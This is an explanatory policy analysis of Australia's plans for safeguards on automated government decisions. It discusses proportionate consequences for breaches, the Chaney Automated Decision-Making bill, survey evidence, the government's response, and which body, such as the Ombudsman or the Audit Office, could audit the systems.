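The consultation paper discusses safeguards at length but has much less on what happens when an agency ignores them. The same duty can have very different effects depending on the consequences of breaching it. Fines are a poor choice for most breaches because one part of the government would mainly be paying another.

A breach could also leave the decision with no legal effect. That is right if the agency had no power to make the decision, but not for every breach. Suppose an agency forgot to list its program in the public register and then granted 320,000 claims. If the omission made all those decisions invalid, people who had done nothing wrong might have to repay the money. Since *Project Blue Sky v Australian Broadcasting Authority* (1998), Australian courts have asked whether Parliament intended a particular breach to make an action invalid. The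 framework should specify which breaches invalidate a decision, rather than leave the question to litigation.

| Breach | A proportionate consequence |
|---|---|
| No legal authority for the decision | The decision is invalid, and the agency corrects every affected case |
| No risk assessment or testing | The agency pauses adverse decisions until it has done the work |
| No notice or explanation | The time limit for seeking review starts only when the agency provides one |
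| No register entry | The agency publishes it by a deadline, and the auditor reports repeated failures to Parliament |

Sacher and Santow propose that people should not be responsible for errors that an automated system materially caused, and that agencies should have to notify everyone affected by such an error. The first rule would have helped Robodebt's victims, but it would need a limit, because someone who noticed that a program had mistakenly paid them A$50,000 should probably not keep the money.

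They would also amend the law to say that the use of automation does not count against something being a "decision". This would reduce the risk, raised by *Pintarich*, that an agency could escape review because no official had thought about the case.

### Cost and duplication

Industry and government agencies are right that the existing duties overlap. An agency that buys a high-risk AI system to assess benefit claims may have to complete an AI impact assessment and a privacy impact assessment, add the system to an internal register, describe it in a privacy policy, publish information under freedom-of-information law and update its AI transparency statement. A new framework could easily add a seventh document that repeats most of the same facts.

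The OAIC, which wants stronger rules, also asks the government to avoid this duplication. An agency could complete one assessment with a common core and extra sections for privacy or AI, then publish the parts that belong in a register. Rules-based systems currently require much less paperwork because the AI requirements do not apply to them. A well-designed framework would therefore reduce paperwork for AI and add some for rules-based systems, which now get too little attention.

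AIIA reports that Canadian agencies have assessed risk inconsistently, and asks for central guidance and standard procedures. Despite its concerns about cost, it would require pilot tests for all high-risk systems, regular internal and external audits, and a power for officials to override wrong results. It mainly objects to publishing algorithms, and would give the technical details to oversight bodies instead.

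AIIA and the department fear that individuals will receive so many notices that they stop reading them. Anderson doesn't think this justifies leaving the notices out. An easy solution seems to be for agencies to put the information in the decision letters they already send.

### What the Chaney bill would do

Kate Chaney, an independent MP from Perth, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026, and Monique Ryan, also an independent MP, seconded it. The bill is the most complete public proposal for what should be compulsory and who should enforce it. It covers "significant automated administrative action" by federal bodies, according to a machine-written summary on OPAX, a site that tracks Parliament (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). The bill therefore goes beyond final decisions, but a lawyer applying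 it would need to check how the text defines "significant".

| Subject | What the bill would do | Where it could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Prohibit unlawful automation, without creating any new power to automate | An agency may wrongly believe its system is lawful |
| Discretion | Generally prevent the automation of discretionary judgements, with some exceptions | A later law can replace the discretion with a formula |
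| Risk | Require an assessment before an agency automates | The agency may grade its own system too low |
| Notice | Require notice and a meaningful explanation for people affected | Some machine-learning systems cannot supply the real reasons |
| Override | Require that humans can override high-risk systems | Staff may rarely use the power |
| Public register | List the government's automated systems | Someone has to look for missing entries |
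| Oversight | Let the Commonwealth Ombudsman review and audit systems | The work needs money and technical staff |

Chaney based the bill on her March 2026 policy paper, though the two may differ in detail. The paper defines automated decision-making as any decision that an automated process makes or materially influences, with or without AI. A use could be high-risk if it significantly affects a person's rights, as cancelling a welfare payment does, if the decision is very complex, or if humans do little to oversee it. Some uses, such as those likely to be unlawful, would be unacceptable.

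For high-risk uses, the paper proposes a quick internal review and an external review that can remake the decision manually. This would prevent a repeat of the limits on the tribunal in National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) cases. The paper also proposes that agencies publish the weights their systems use and the results of pre-launch tests, with as few exceptions as possible to protect commercial secrets or prevent people from gaming the systems.

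The jobseeker compliance system is a good test of the bill. Chaney's limit on automating discretion would presumably have made the automatic cancellations unlawful, but they were already unlawful. DEWR did not know it was automating a discretion, so another prohibition might have changed nothing. The explanations and the Ombudsman's audits would have been more likely to expose the fault.

The bill would probably have been more useful against Robodebt. The government would have had to explain income averaging to everyone who received a debt, and an audit would have raised the question of the system's legal basis. But the scheme continued despite public criticism, and it might well have continued despite an adverse audit finding too, unless that finding had forced a pause.

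### How much support there is

Kate Chaney MP cites a survey of 761 people in her electorate, Curtin. More than 80 per cent were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to help make decisions, and nearly 80 per cent supported compulsory rules in legislation. Chaney called the results "an overwhelming call for basic accountability". That is a fair description of the respondents' views, but the survey did not cover the rest of Australia.

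The survey's respondents may not represent Australians as a whole. People in one part of Perth may differ from other Australians, and those who answer an MP's survey about automation may care about it more than their neighbours do. The sample of 761 is large enough, since a random national sample of that size would measure a figure of 80 per cent to within about three percentage points.

Nearly 85 per cent of respondents wanted to know when an agency had automated a decision about them, but only about 65 per cent supported publishing how each system works. Some people may want a clear letter about their own case but care less about the algorithm.

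The OAIC's 2023 survey of Australian attitudes to privacy found that only 21 per cent of respondents were comfortable with government agencies using AI to make decisions about them, and that 89 per cent thought they should have a right to know when an automated decision that could affect them uses their personal information. The survey is better evidence of national opinion, although the first figure concerns AI and is weak evidence of attitudes to automating simple calculations.

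Seniors' and disability groups support Chaney's main aims. In The Medical Republic's article *No more Robodebt*, Patricia Sparrow, who runs the Council on the Ageing, said people need access to "a real person with authority to review and change" a decision. In the same article, Ross Joyce of the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations called for human oversight and a meaningful right to human review.

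### The government's response and the bill's prospects

That week, the Kyabram Free Press article *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* reported that the government was unlikely to support the bill. A spokesperson for Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said her department was still consulting widely to make the framework "appropriate, effective, and durable". The article says the government is working on its own bill, but the spokesperson promised only a framework.

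There is a fair case for taking time, because a law covering everything from tax refunds to border control could disrupt useful services if Parliament gets a definition wrong. Agencies also need to know what they will have to change. It is harder to explain why so little has appeared since the public consultation closed in January 2025. Chaney told reporters "This can be done" as she held up her bill.

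She also objects to fixing one system at a time. She said the government's planned change to aged care applies only to "clearly incorrect" results and does not cover the NDIS, welfare payments or "another government agency that none of us are watching".

The bill has little chance of passing unless the government changes its mind, because Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives. OPAX records no vote on it. Of the five other bills by Chaney that OPAX lists, four have dropped off the House's agenda and one is still pending. The Senate could pass a similar bill, as it did with the aged care override, but Labor could stop it in the House.

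Chaney may have more success amending a government bill. On 28 October 2026 the House passed the digital duty of care bill after the government accepted amendments from her, including one on chatbots that encourage children to depend on them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which cites The Guardian. If Rowland introduces her own bill on automated decisions, Chaney's text will be a ready source of amendments.

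In the UK, Lord Clement-Jones, an opposition peer, made a similar attempt by introducing a bill to make public bodies assess the impact of their automated systems and meet transparency standards (UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*).

### Whether the government has a coherent plan

Henry Fraser, a legal academic at the Queensland University of Technology, argued after the July 2026 announcement that its five "AI safety priorities" were mostly old policies that the government had neglected for months or years. He could not see how they fitted together or who would make sure they did. The Prime Minister was setting up an Office of AI, but its role and powers were unclear.

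Fraser's best evidence is the government's decision to abandon the "mandatory guardrails", which would have imposed basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency on organisations that supply or use AI in high-risk settings. The government dropped them after two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, with almost no explanation. In February 2026 it also scrapped an expert group on AI that it had spent 15 months and A$200,000 setting up.

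The department designed its 2024 options for automated decisions to fit the guardrails. The consultation paper repeatedly justifies a safeguard by saying that it matches one of them, and both AIIA and the Human Technology Institute asked for the two sets of rules to align. Part of what those submissions assumed no longer exists, so the framework will have to set its own requirements for matters such as testing and record-keeping.

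After Fraser wrote, the government released a draft privacy bill in August, and the duty of care bill, which he had called a "possible bright spot", passed the House in October. The Coalition opposes the duty of care bill, and it is unclear whether the Senate will pass it. These steps are evidence against his prediction of general drift, but the government has published nothing comparable on automated decisions.

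### Who could audit the systems

Recommendation 17.2 was that the government consider a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions. Anderson told the department that the framework should settle this now "rather than at a future point of time". So far the government has strengthened the Ombudsman's general powers but has not created an audit programme.

In *Action to stop Robodebt happening again*, Dreyfus (2025), then Attorney-General, explained that the new powers respond to the royal commission's finding that officials had misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt. Public servants now have a legal duty to assist investigations. Withholding reasonable help is an offence, except where access would pose an unacceptable security risk to electronic records, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*. The changes came with A$2.3 million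 over four years, then A$700,000 a year, for the team that handles complaints.

| Possible auditor | Independence | Technical skill | Powers | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | High | Strong on administrative law, but would need more data specialists | Can obtain records and publish findings, but only recommend changes | Small increase after Robodebt, meant for complaints |
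| Australian National Audit Office | High, and reports to Parliament | Experienced auditors who can hire specialists | Can obtain records and report publicly, but not order changes | Larger, but has to cover the whole government |
| Digital Transformation Agency | Low, because it is part of the government it would audit | Strong on digital systems | Runs the AI policy, but agencies do not need its permission | Would need money for audits |
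| OAIC | High | Strong on privacy and disclosure | Can make binding privacy rulings, but does not judge whether a benefit decision is right | Shared between privacy and freedom of information |
| A new body | Depends on its Act | Could recruit the right specialists | Whatever Parliament gives it | Entirely new money, and slow to set up |

An outside check can find where an agency has not followed its own procedures, as the Audit Office showed in February 2025. It reported that the tax office's arrangements for governing AI were only partly effective. The tax office had 43 AI models in use in May 2024 and had not completed its own data ethics assessments for about three-quarters of them. It had these problems even though it is one of the four agencies that openly disclose their automation. The tax office agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations.

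That audit examined how the tax office managed its models, not whether the models were accurate. A later Audit Office report looked at the aged care assessment system, including its algorithm and the long waits for an assessment. These reports are valuable, but the office audits a limited number of topics each year, which also have to cover defence projects, grants and other federal work. It could not inspect every high-risk program regularly without more staff.

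Sacher and Santow suggest that an independent committee, modelled on the AI Review Committee in New South Wales, approve systems before agencies use them. Approval could stop a bad system before it harms anyone, but it would not catch a problem caused by a change in the law four years later. The same body should probably not both approve and audit systems, since it might be reluctant to find fault with one it had approved. Sacher and Santow also propose an AI Commissioner, who would advise the government and its regulators but not audit systems.

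The Ombudsman seems the best choice for regular audits because it already receives complaints and has investigated both the jobseeker system and the aged care tool. The Digital Transformation Agency could compile the register, and the OAIC could check what agencies publish. The Audit Office could occasionally examine whether the whole arrangement works.

The Ombudsman's main weakness is that agencies can ignore its recommendations, as the health department showed when it only "noted" a recommendation about an aged care override. Parliament could require an agency to pause a system's adverse decisions after a serious finding, unless the minister gives Parliament written reasons for continuing. Elected politicians would keep the final say, but they could not let the decisions continue without explaining why.

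Funding may matter as much as powers. Suppose an audit takes two specialists six months and each specialist costs A$175,000 a year. The A$700,000 would pay for four people, who could complete four audits a year if they stopped handling complaints. If the government had 100 high-risk systems, auditing each one every three years would take about 33 specialists and cost about A$5.8 million a year. Nobody outside government knows how many systems there are, which is another reason to start with the register.
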